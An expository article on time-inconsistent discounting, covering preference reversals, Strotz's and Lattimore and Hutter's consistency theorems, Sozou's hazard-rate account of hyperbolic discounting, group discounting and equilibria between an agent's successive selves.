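# Time-inconsistent discounting, precommitment and self-modification of time preference

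## Discount functions and preference reversals

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as spending now or saving, or doing an unpleasant job today or a longer one in a fortnight. People usually value an outcome less the later it comes, which economists call discounting. Since 1937 economists have mostly described discounting with Paul Samuelson's discounted-utility model. In the model, a person values a plan by multiplying the utility (benefit, on a single scale) it will bring in each period by a weight that shrinks with delay, then adding up the results. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone behaves this way. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attributed the model's success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula, rather than to evidence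 that people choose this way.

Whether an agent keeps to its own plans depends on the shape of those weights. It does with the shape Samuelson chose, but with most others it will sometimes abandon a plan when the time comes to act, even though it has learned nothing new. An agent that foresees this has a reason to restrict its later choices or, if it can modify itself, to change how it discounts the future.

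### Weights and rates

The discount function D(t) is the weight that an agent now gives to a unit of utility arriving after delay t, with D(0) = 1. If D is 0.5 at ten days, the agent would give up one unit today for anything above two units in ten days. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) defines the discount rate at delay t as −D′(t)/D(t), the proportional speed at which the weight falls. In discrete time, the rate from period n to period n + 1 is D(n)/D(n+1) − 1. An agent can give the far future very little weight and still have a low discount rate there, which means it weights one distant day almost the same as the next.

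Exponential discounting has D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Its discount rate is ln(1/δ), which is the same at every delay. In discrete time the weights are 1, δ, δ² and so on, a pattern often called geometric.

Hyperbolic discounting uses the discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed in the 1980s. Its discount rate, −D′(t)/D(t), is k/(1 + kt). The rate starts at k, falls to half that at t = 1/k, and continues falling toward zero.

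Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. Every future period is discounted once by β, and by a further factor of δ for each period of delay. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the form in 1968 to model how generations care about one another, and Laibson later used it to model conflict between a person's present and future selves. Economists like it because it keeps most of the simple algebra of exponential discounting.

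| Discount function | First weights | Rate from today to tomorrow | Rate from day 30 to day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 1, 0.97, 0.941 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per day | 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 100% | 3.2% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1, 0.594, 0.588 | 68% | 1.0% |

The values of β and δ are those Laibson used to draw his curves, and the period here is one day. The hyperbolic agent is impatient almost entirely over short delays. At a delay of a year, it still gives a unit of utility a weight of 1/366, more than 180 times the exponential agent's weight, so it is not simply the most impatient of the three.

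### A reversal worked through

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that discounts a reward t days away by a factor of 1/(1 + t). On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. The amounts are money in the original, but they can stand for utility here.

On Monday the 16 is one day off, so the agent values it at 16 × 1/2 = 8. The 30 is two days off, so the agent values it at 30 × 1/3 = 10 and wants to wait for it when Tuesday comes. On Tuesday the 16 is immediate and worth its full 16, while the 30 is one day off and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15. The agent now takes the 16, although the offer is the same and it has learned nothing since Monday. This is a preference reversal, a change in which of two dated rewards an agent prefers that is caused only by the passage of time. An agent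 is time-consistent if its preferences never reverse in this way, so that the plan it judges best now is the one it will still judge best later, unless something unexpected happens.

The agent changes its mind because the weight of Wednesday relative to Tuesday falls from 0.667 (1/3 to 1/2) on Monday to 0.5 on Tuesday. The agent prefers to wait when this ratio is above 16/30, or 0.533, which lies between the two values. If the earlier payment were 10, the agent would prefer to wait on both days, and if it were 25, the agent would plan on Monday to take it and then do so. If the agent can reconsider at any hour, it prefers the 30 until about three and a half hours before the first payment is due.

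An exponential discounter with the same choice compares 16δ with 30δ² on Monday, and 16 with 30δ on Tuesday. Dividing both of Monday's values by δ gives Tuesday's values, so the agent's preference cannot change. If δ is above 0.533, the agent waits. If δ is 0.4, it takes the 16, as it planned to on Monday, so an agent can be time-consistent without being patient.

The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table also waits for the 30 on both days, because its ratio falls from 0.99 on Monday to 0.594 on Tuesday but stays above 0.533. If the earlier payment is raised to 20, the agent's preference reverses from the later payment on Monday, when it values the two at 11.9 and 17.6, to the earlier one on Tuesday, when it values them at 20 and 17.8.

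Preferences about costs can reverse, as preferences about rewards do. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that on February 1 virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off. They offer this as casual observation rather than data. They call the tendency present bias, a term still in use.

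Some apparent reversals have nothing to do with discounting. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who likes wine now and then but not every day. This person had none yesterday and would like some today. They also know that they will drink wine nine days from now, so they would rather have none on the tenth day. Their preferences for the two dates differ because only the tenth day follows a day with wine. When the tenth day arrives, they will still prefer to have none, so their preference does not reverse.

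### Delay and calendar date

On Tuesday, Miller and Yampolskiy's agent restarted its discount curve, giving Tuesday a weight of 1 and Wednesday a weight of 1/2, though it did not have to. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) asked what weight he gives to the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. The weight may depend on how far off that day is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. If distance matters, he will probably give the day more weight as it approaches, but if only the date matters, the weight will stay the same.

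Sliding discounting weights rewards by their distance from the present, so the same curve moves forward with the agent. In date-fixed discounting, each calendar date keeps its relative weight as time passes. Suppose the agent in the example permanently fixes its weights on Monday at 1 for Monday, 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday. On Tuesday it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits for the 30. Rescaling the weights so that Tuesday counts as 1 gives 16 and 20, which leaves the choice unchanged because only the ratio matters. Seen from Monday, this agent's discount rate falls with delay as before, but its preferences never reverse.

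An agent that applies a constant discount rate to all delays on any given day can still break its plans if the rate changes from day to day, as Frederick and colleagues point out in a footnote. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, and its daily discount factor δ is 0.6 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday. On Monday it values the two rewards at 9.6 and 10.8, so it plans to wait for the larger one. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the smaller one.

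*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) covers all these cases by giving the agent a separate list of weights for each age it reaches. The weights at one age are not enough to tell whether the agent is time-consistent, as two of the paper's examples show. An agent with a constant horizon values everything in the next H steps equally and ignores the rest, so its horizon moves forward with each step. An agent with a fixed lifetime values everything equally up to a set date. The two can have identical weights on the day they start, but only the agent with the fixed lifetime is time-consistent.

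In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) proves that, for preferences over dated payments, any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Preferences at one moment are stationary if adding the same delay to two payments never changes which one the agent prefers. Preferences are time-invariant if moving both the payments and the moment of judging by the same amount of time never changes the agent's ranking.

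Suppose a person says today that they would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. These choices violate stationarity, but nobody has yet observed the person changing their mind. Predicting that they will do so in a month requires assuming that their preferences are time-invariant. Strotz's proof that an agent keeps to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate relies on the same assumption, since discounting in his model depends on the delay from the present, not the calendar date.

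### Pure time preference

Pure time preference is caring less about something only because it is later, apart from risk, interest or changed circumstances. An agent might take 16 on Tuesday over 30 on Wednesday without caring any less about Wednesday, for example because it doubts that the payer will still be solvent. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" only for the preference for utility sooner rather than later, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome.

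The distinction is hard to see in behaviour because different causes can produce the same curve. Lattimore and Hutter note that geometric weights suit an agent that has a fixed chance of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. If that chance is 3%, the agent's weights match the exponential row in the table, though it may have no pure time preference. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent who can borrow and lend at interest rate i will also trade present for future money as an exponential discounter would, with δ = 1/(1 + i). At 5% interest, δ is about 0.952, regardless of how much the agent cares about its later utility.

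Growing wealth is another reason to discount goods without discounting utility. A person who expects to be richer in ten years will get less out of an extra hundred dollars then than now. Economists therefore distinguish two rates, which Heal's *Discounting* calls the utility discount rate and the consumption discount rate. Pure time preference concerns utility. An agent that reasoned itself out of all pure time preference would still have to allow for death, default and the price of credit.

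### Agents that foresee their reversals

Models of time-inconsistent agents usually treat the agent at each moment as a separate self, with its own preferences and control over what it does at that moment. The agent's behavior depends on its beliefs about its later selves. A naive agent wrongly expects to follow its plan. On Monday it expects to get the 30, so it takes no precautions, and on Tuesday it takes the 16. A sophisticated agent has the same preferences but predicts how its later selves will choose, so it knows on Monday that it won't get the 30. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat these as extremes and think that people show elements of both.

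Strotz named two things that an agent with such foresight can do. One is precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise options that a later self would otherwise take. In the example, any fine over 1 on Tuesday's payment would be enough, because it would leave the Tuesday self with less than 15. The Monday self would give up up to 2 units of utility to have the fine in place. Strotz said he precommitted himself by having his salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest.

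Consistent planning means choosing the best plan among those that later selves will carry out. Suppose the agent could also take 9 immediately on Monday. The naive agent turns it down because it expects to wait for the 30, which it values at 10 on Monday. On Tuesday it takes the 16 instead, which it valued at only 8 on Monday. The consistent planner foresees that it would take the 16, so it compares 9 with 8 and takes the 9.

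Neither strategy changes the discount function. Strotz thought that upbringing sometimes could, and that a person's function might become "log-linear or perhaps even constant". A log-linear function is exponential, with the same discount rate at every delay. A constant function gives every delay a weight of 1, so the discount rate is zero. Reflection could lead to either of these, but time consistency requires neither, since the agent with date-fixed weights is time-consistent without a constant rate.

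We can ask three separate questions about an agent that thinks hard about its own discounting: whether it will keep its plans and by what means, whether it will settle on a constant discount rate, and whether that rate will be near zero. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, argues for a constant rate from temporal neutrality, the view that when a benefit comes should not in itself affect how much it counts. Philosophers have more often taken neutrality to rule out pure time preference altogether. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, observes that even people who reject self-interest as a theory of rationality mostly accept that we should not care less about our further future merely because it is further off. Consistency does not require a rate near zero, since the exponential discounter with δ = 0.4 never breaks a plan but gives a unit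 of utility a week away a weight of less than 0.002.

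## Proofs about which agents keep to their plans

An agent keeps to its plans exactly when the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as time passes. If the weights depend only on the delay from the present, only exponential discounting meets this condition. If they can also depend on the calendar date, the agent can follow any pattern of discounting that keeps the relative weights fixed.

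### Discounting by delay

Strotz imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up by a certain date. Each extra unit consumed at one time adds less utility, so it pays to spread the stock out. Let m(t) be the marginal utility of consumption at date t, meaning the utility that a little more consumption would add then. Under the best plan as seen from time 0, discounted marginal utility is the same at every date:

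D(t) × m(t) = constant

If the product were higher at one date than at another, the consumer could gain by moving some consumption to that date. Since the product is constant, marginal utility must rise along the plan exactly as fast as the weight falls:

m′(t)/m(t) = −D′(t)/D(t)

The right-hand side is the discount rate at delay t. Suppose the consumer follows this plan until some later time s and then reconsiders. Date t is now only t − s away, so the best plan for the remaining stock satisfies

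m′(t)/m(t) = −D′(t − s)/D(t − s)

The consumer will confirm the original plan only if m(t) is the same in both equations, which requires the discount rate at delay t to equal the rate at delay t − s. This must hold for every t and s, so the rate must be the same at all delays, which is true only of an exponential discount function. Strotz called this the harmony case.

A small example shows how a consumer with hyperbolic weights departs from a plan. If marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. A consumer with hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 has 66 units to last from Monday to Wednesday, and plans to use 36, 18 and 12. On Tuesday 30 units are left, but Tuesday and Wednesday now have weights of 1 and 1/2, so the consumer uses 20 instead of the planned 18 and leaves 10. An exponential consumer with δ = 1/2 and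 a stock of 70 plans to use 40, 20 and 10. This consumer also has 30 units left on Tuesday, and uses 20 of them as planned.

Strotz also proves the result in a more general form, in which utility at a date can depend on memories, habits or expectations in any way, as long as neither the utility function nor the constraints change with the moment of planning. Two selves agree about every possible plan only if one self's weights are a fixed positive multiple of the other's. For a sliding discount function, this means that D(s + t) = D(s) × D(t) for all s and t, which only exponential functions satisfy. In Strotz's example, a person who discounts at a constant rate gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance whether they plan in 1956 or in 1957, and so divides consumption between the two years in the same way.

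The theorem concerns every choice an agent might face, so a hyperbolic agent can go a long time without breaking a plan if it happens to meet only choices like the one between 10 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, where it prefers to wait on both days. The theorem also gives no reason for discounting at a constant rate, as Strotz acknowledged directly after proving it. It allows a rate of zero, since an agent that gives every delay a weight of 1 never changes its mind either.

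In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) restate the theorem for artificial agents that choose actions to collect rewards. They illustrate it with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a utility of 30. An agent with weights of 1/(1 + t) values the whole sequence at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it buys the membership. At the next step it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home. By its original weights, it ends up with −1, when it would have had 0 if it had not bought the membership.

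### Weights that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter drop the assumption that an agent applies the same discount curve at every age. At each time step in their model, the agent acts and receives a reward between 0 and 1 from an environment that may be partly random. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. Lattimore and Hutter call the table of these weights, with one list for each age, a discount matrix. An agent is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the policy that is best by its weights at one age is still best by its weights at every later age.

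They prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each age k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every date t from k onward.

In other words, the agent's weights at any age must be its first weights, all multiplied by the same positive number. This condition is enough because it multiplies the value of every plan by that number, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged.

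Lattimore and Hutter prove that the condition is also necessary by considering a choice between a reward at date t₁ and another at date t₂, with sizes set so that the agent at age 1 is indifferent. A consistent agent must also be indifferent at age k, because otherwise a slight change in one reward would make the two selves disagree. Both selves can be indifferent only if the ratio between the weights of t₁ and t₂ is the same at both ages. The same argument applies to every pair of dates, so the weights at age k must be proportional to those at age 1.

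The table compares a sliding agent and a date-fixed agent that have the same hyperbolic weights on Monday. The date-fixed agent's Monday weights are multiplied by 2 on Tuesday and by 3 on Wednesday so that the current day always counts as 1.

| Agent and day of judging | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, on Monday | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Sliding agent, on Tuesday | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
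| Sliding agent, on Wednesday | – | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| Date-fixed agent, on Tuesday | – | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Date-fixed agent, on Wednesday | – | – | 1 | 3/4 |

The sliding agent's weights change their proportions from one day to the next, which is why it reversed its choice between 16 and 30.

Strotz's theorem has a short proof. In a sliding matrix, tomorrow's list of weights is today's moved one place along, so d(2, t + 1) = d(1, t). If the agent is also consistent, d(2, t + 1) = α(2) × d(1, t + 1). Together these give d(1, t + 1) = d(1, t)/α(2). Each weight is therefore the same fraction of the one before, so the agent discounts geometrically with δ = 1/α(2).

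Without the sliding assumption, the theorem rules out very little. An agent can start with any list of weights and will be consistent if it keeps that list. Lattimore and Hutter note that, apart from rescaling, every consistent agent can be built this way. A consistent agent's discount rate may fall with delay, as in the table, or rise. An agent with date-fixed weights of 1, 1/2, 1/16 and 1/512 for the first four days discounts more steeply each day and is far more impatient than any agent described so far, but it never breaks a plan. A consistent agent could even ignore every second day. Consistency requires only that the rate of exchange between any two dates stay the same, so an agent that merely wants to stop breaking its plans has no reason yet to adopt a constant discount rate or a low one.

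A separate problem arises if the future has no end. The hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a reward of 1 every day forever and a reward of 2 every day forever both have infinite value. An agent that does not discount has the same problem. Lattimore and Hutter deal with it by considering only environments in which the value still to be gained eventually shrinks to nothing, or by raising the hyperbolic denominator to a power above 1, which makes the sum finite. The geometric weights of exponential discounting, with δ below 1, always have a finite sum. Many other steeply falling weights share this convenience, and it has nothing to do with whether an agent keeps its plans.

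### An agent that postpones forever

Time-inconsistent agents can wait too long for rewards as well as take them too early. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that never collects anything because it always prefers to wait. It has a constant horizon of two steps, so it counts only the current step and the next. It can take a single reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on toward 1.

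At the first step the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step. Both lie within its horizon and have a weight of 1, so it decides to wait and take the 2/3. At the second step the horizon has moved to include a reward of 3/4 at the third, so the agent waits again. At the hundredth step it gives up a reward of about 0.990 for one about 0.0001 larger, which it will not collect either. Because it waits at every step, its total reward is zero.

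An agent with geometric weights eventually takes the reward. At the first step, it values waiting n steps at δⁿ(n + 1)/(n + 2). If δ is 0.9, waiting 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 or 0.583 respectively, so the agent plans to wait two steps for a reward of 3/4, and it follows that plan. An agent with a fixed lifetime of two steps takes the reward of 2/3 at the second step.

Lattimore and Hutter call this the worst behaviour that time-inconsistency can produce. They add that programs often have such a moving horizon, for example game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. These programs seem to run into serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing in this way. The agent in the example is naive, since it always expects to take the reward at the next step. An agent that foresaw its postponement would face a different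 problem, to which Lattimore and Hutter apply game theory.

The example might suggest that any small departure from consistency is dangerous, such as a rounding error in a program that is supposed to discount geometrically. Lattimore and Hutter prove that it is not. They define regret as the value of the agent's best plan minus the value of what it will in fact do, both judged by its weights at age 1. For two ages j and k, let Δ(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of weights, over the dates that both lists cover. Then

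regret ≤ ε + Δ(1, T) + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(T − 1, T),

where T is the first date from which the best plan has no more than ε left to gain. If the weights hardly change from one age to the next, the agent loses little. Suppose that the lists for successive ages differ by 0.001 in total and that nothing is left to gain from step 50 onward. The 49 yearly or daily changes add up to 0.049, and Δ(1, 50) cannot exceed their sum, so the regret is below 0.1 in a task where a single step can yield a reward of 1. The same reasoning covers a program that cuts off a geometric sum at some great depth.

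The bound cannot be much improved in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which all the differences Δ have the same small value and the regret grows by nearly that value with each step, so small inconsistencies can add up over a long task. For very inconsistent agents the bound is too loose to be useful. The agent that postpones forever loses 2/3, but its bound is 4. The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. An exponential agent that resets the present to 1 every day has different lists at different ages, so the bound is positive even though the regret is zero. Rescaling a list never changes what the agent does, so the comparison is most informative when the lists are scaled to match as closely as possible.

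### What a constant rate takes for granted

Halevy's result that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third has a short proof. Suppose a person's preferences are time-invariant and time-consistent, and that today they are indifferent between $100 now and $105 tomorrow. Time invariance implies that 30 days from now they will be indifferent between $100 that day and $105 the day after. Time consistency implies that they are already indifferent between those two payments today. So adding 30 days to both payments has not changed their preference, which is what stationarity means. The other two cases work the same way. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) extends the result from single payments to whole streams of consumption.

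An agent can therefore have all three properties, one of them or none, but never exactly two. Four kinds of agent illustrate this:

| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with the same rate every day | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential, with a rate that changes from day to day | yes | no | no |
| Hyperbolic, sliding | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, date-fixed | no | no | yes |

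In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study an agent that discounts exponentially but whose discount rate changes over time, partly to model people who think more about the future as they grow older.

Economists long treated stationarity and consistency as nearly the same thing. Tjalling Koopmans derived exponential discounting from stationarity in 1960. In 1964 he and his co-authors warned, in a passage Millner and Heal quote, that stationarity concerns only the preferences guiding present decisions and implies nothing about the preferences that will apply a period later.

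An argument from consistency to a constant rate therefore also needs time invariance as a premise, and it is not obvious that a rational agent must satisfy it. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. The best case for time invariance is that no date is special. If so, the date-fixed agent in the table on weights seems arbitrary, because its patience depends on how long ago it started. It gives the next day a weight of 1/2 on its first day and 100/101 after 99 days. Two such agents that started at different times would respond differently to the same offer, although they have the same information about it. This objection has force if an agent's weights reflect only a preference about dates, but it fails if the agent has become more patient because of something it has learned.

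### A hyperbolic curve from an unknown risk

In 1998 Peter Sozou described an agent of this kind. Suppose a promised reward may disappear before it arrives, and the chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard rate, is a constant λ. The probability that the reward survives to time t is then e^(−λt). An agent with no pure time preference should multiply the reward by this probability, and so discount exponentially at rate λ.

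The agent may not know λ, however. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives the probability distribution that Sozou assumed for it, which is itself exponential and has mean k:

p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

The agent should now weight a reward at delay t by its average chance of survival over all the possible values of λ:

D(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The result is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. Every possible hazard rate gives an exponential curve, but the average of the curves is hyperbolic. The cases with a high hazard rate contribute almost nothing at long delays, because a reward exposed to such a risk would probably have disappeared by then. What remains at long delays comes mostly from the cases with a low hazard rate, where one more day makes little difference.

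Suppose the agent waits for a time s and the reward is still available. The reward's survival is evidence that λ is low. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its earlier probability for each λ by e^(−λs), the chance that the reward would have lasted this long. The new distribution is again exponential, with its mean reduced from k to k/(1 + ks). If k is 1 per day, the agent initially assigns a 37% probability to a hazard rate above 1 per day. After nine days without a loss, that probability is below 0.01%, and the expected hazard rate is 0.1 per day.

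Replacing k with k/(1 + ks) in the discount function gives the weight on a reward a further time t away:

(1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t))

This equals D(s + t)/D(s), the agent's original weight for that date divided by its original weight for the present date. Its weights at time s are therefore a rescaled copy of its first weights, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires, and the agent is time-consistent. With k = 1 per day, the formula gives the date-fixed agent's weights in the table above: 1, 2/3 and 1/2 on Tuesday, and 1 and 3/4 on Wednesday. If somebody offers this agent either 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, and the offer still stands on Tuesday, the agent waits for the 30 as planned.

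To behave like the sliding agent, it would have to go back to Monday's probabilities every morning and ignore that the reward had survived. This would be reasonable only if a different person made a new promise each day, since the survival of yesterday's promise may then be no evidence about today's. The agent would then apply the same steep curve to every new offer while keeping all its plans about old ones.

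*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) extends the result from the exponential distribution to the gamma family, which includes it and has a shape parameter a and a rate parameter b. The average survival curve is then 1/(1 + t/b)^a, and the expected hazard rate after surviving to time t is a/(b + t), which falls toward zero whatever the parameters. Sozou's case has a = 1 and b = 1/k. Uncertainty about interest rates can have a similar effect. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), as reported by Said, found that if the interest rate follows a certain kind of random walk, the best discount function approaches a hyperbolic one at long delays.

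The learning agent is compatible with Strotz's theorem. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, separates pure time preference from the risk that a reward will disappear or that the agent will die. He proves that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is time-consistent if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, whatever form the risk takes. For a time-consistent agent, the discount rate that an observer would measure at a given delay is a constant rate of pure time preference plus the hazard rate at that delay, so it falls with delay exactly when the hazard rate does.

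It is less clear whether this describes people. After childhood the risk of death rises with age, which should make people less patient about the distant future. Halevy suggests that people do not know how frail they are, and that those who survive learn that they are probably robust. If they learn this fast enough to outweigh the effect of ageing, their expected hazard rate will fall. The risk that somebody will break a promise is a more plausible explanation for choices about next week or next month, because the risk of death over that time is tiny.

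An unknown hazard rate cannot explain why people change their minds, because it predicts the opposite, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. They return to O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, in which people plan to do some unpleasant work on April 1 but then put it off, even though this adds an hour of work. As the date approaches and the work still needs doing, these people should conclude that the hazard rate is low, care even more about the extra hour and be more determined to work on April 1. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that writers have used "hyperbolic discounting" for two different things. Sozou compared separate choices with longer and shorter delays, whereas O'Donoghue and Rabin, like Strotz, were concerned with a single choice considered at different times.

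Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, either crop may ripen early, and crows may eat the fruit at any time. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen on day 20. Each crop has a 4% chance per day of ripening before its due date, and the crows' hazard rate is 0.1 per day. By their formula, the raspberries are worth about 4.7 to the bird at the start and the blackberries 5.6. Just before day 10, if neither crop has ripened, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries 8.2, so the bird does better to switch to the raspberries.

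The bird's preference has changed, but it is still time-consistent, because it has learned that the blackberries did not ripen early, and the chance that they would was much of their appeal. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution has given animals and people urges that suit this kind of uncertainty, and that these urges lead to real inconsistency when the timing of a reward is unusual. Given their model and Sozou's, neither a falling discount rate nor a change of mind proves that an agent is time-inconsistent, unless one also knows what the agent has learned in the meantime.

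### Groups whose members discount at different rates

The average of several exponential curves can also describe a group of people. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider a group that shares a stream of consumption and chooses what maximises its members' total utility. Each member discounts at a different constant rate. If the members' discount factors δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's average weight at delay t is ∫ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t). Sozou's agent has the same curve when k = 1, because an even spread of δ corresponds to an exponential distribution of discount rates with mean 1.

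The group, however, breaks its plans. Jackson and Yariv give an example with two people, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. If they can each have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, their total discounted utility is 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the day comes, the totals are again 20 and 19.5, and they take the 10, although neither of them has changed their mind.

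They prove that this happens in any group that maximises a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities, if at least two members with positive weight have different discount factors. Everyone's preferences count at short delays, but at long delays the impatient members give both options almost no weight, so the patient members decide. Jackson and Yariv also prove a more general result about combining members' preferences into one utility function for the group. If that function respects unanimous preferences and satisfies their definition of time consistency, it must follow the preferences of one member.

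The same averaging can mislead researchers. Jackson and Yariv note that a researcher who fits one discount function to the average choices of a mixed population will find present bias even if every person in it discounts at a constant rate. In laboratory experiments, they also had subjects choose consumption streams for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias in these choices, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

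Sozou's agent and the group begin with the same discount curve. As time passes and the reward survives, the agent lowers its probability for the high hazard rates, while the group continues to give Constantine the same weight as Patience. Millner and Heal show that the group could keep its plans by adjusting its members' weights as the agent adjusts its probabilities. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes time invariance, so the conflict disappears if the weights are allowed to change. They prove that such a group is time-consistent exactly when each member's weight after τ periods is proportional to the original weight multiplied by δ^τ, where δ is that member's discount factor.

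If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, their weights a day later must be 5/13 and 8/13. The group then values 15 units tomorrow at 15 × (5/13 × 0.5 + 8/13 × 0.8), or about 10.3, and waits as planned. But Constantine soon has almost no influence, since his weight is less than 1% after ten days. Millner and Heal think this can be fair. The group would make the same choices if it gave both people constant weights and counted each person's utility over the whole period, discounted to the day they started. On this view, Constantine has less say later because he cared most about the early days and the group took that into account at the time. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible when the decision-makers are replaced, as they are between generations.

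Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person may also be a collection of motives with different discount rates. Such a person would break plans even if each motive alone would keep them. Under Millner and Heal's condition, the person could keep every plan without settling on a single rate, but only if the impatient motives steadily lost influence.

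## Models of agents that cannot bind their later selves

An agent that foresees it will break its plans but cannot bind its later selves can still follow Strotz's strategy of consistent planning. Economists now analyse this as a game between the agent's selves.

### One player per day

In Lattimore and Hutter's version of the game, each self chooses the action for one time step and values rewards using the agent's weights at that age. In their example, an agent can stop on Monday and receive 4, or receive 1 and go on. If it goes on, it can stop on Tuesday and receive 3, or receive 1 that day and 3 on Wednesday. Monday's self gives the three days weights of 2, 1 and 2. Tuesday's self gives the two remaining days weights of 3 and 1.

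| Course of action | Rewards | Value to Monday's self | Value to Tuesday's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on Monday | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Stop on Tuesday | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on to Wednesday | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last decision. Tuesday's self will stop, because it values stopping at 9 and going on at 6. Monday's self would most like to go on to Wednesday, but it knows that Tuesday's self will stop, which is worth only 5 to it, so it stops at once for 8. A naive agent would go on in the hope of 9 and end up with 5.

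The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that at every point the agent could reach, no self would gain by changing its own action while the other selves keep to theirs.

An agent that plays such an equilibrium can behave in a way that no single list of weights would produce. Suppose the reward for stopping on Tuesday falls from 3 to 1. Tuesday's self now values stopping at 3 and going on at 6, so it goes on. Monday's self therefore goes on too, because it can now get the course it values most, at 9. The agent has switched from taking 4 on Monday to taking the stream 1, 1, 3, although the only reward that changed belongs to an option it takes in neither case. Lattimore and Hutter use a random mixture of these two situations to prove that equilibrium play is not ordinary maximisation with a different discount function.

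They also prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the agent has finitely many actions and the value still to be gained approaches zero over time. They cut the task off after N steps, find an equilibrium by backward induction, and then let N grow. Because there are only finitely many actions at each point, some of these equilibria must agree over longer and longer opening stretches. The policy these equilibria converge to is an equilibrium of the endless task, because rewards beyond the cut-off matter less and less as N grows.

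A sophisticated agent may have more than one equilibrium policy. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step horizon postpones a growing reward forever if it is naive. If it is sophisticated, it waits at a given step only if it expects to take the reward at the next one. In one equilibrium, the selves at odd steps would take the reward and those at even steps would wait, so the agent receives 1/2 at the first step. In the other, the selves at even steps would take it and those at odd steps would wait, so the agent receives 2/3 at the second step.

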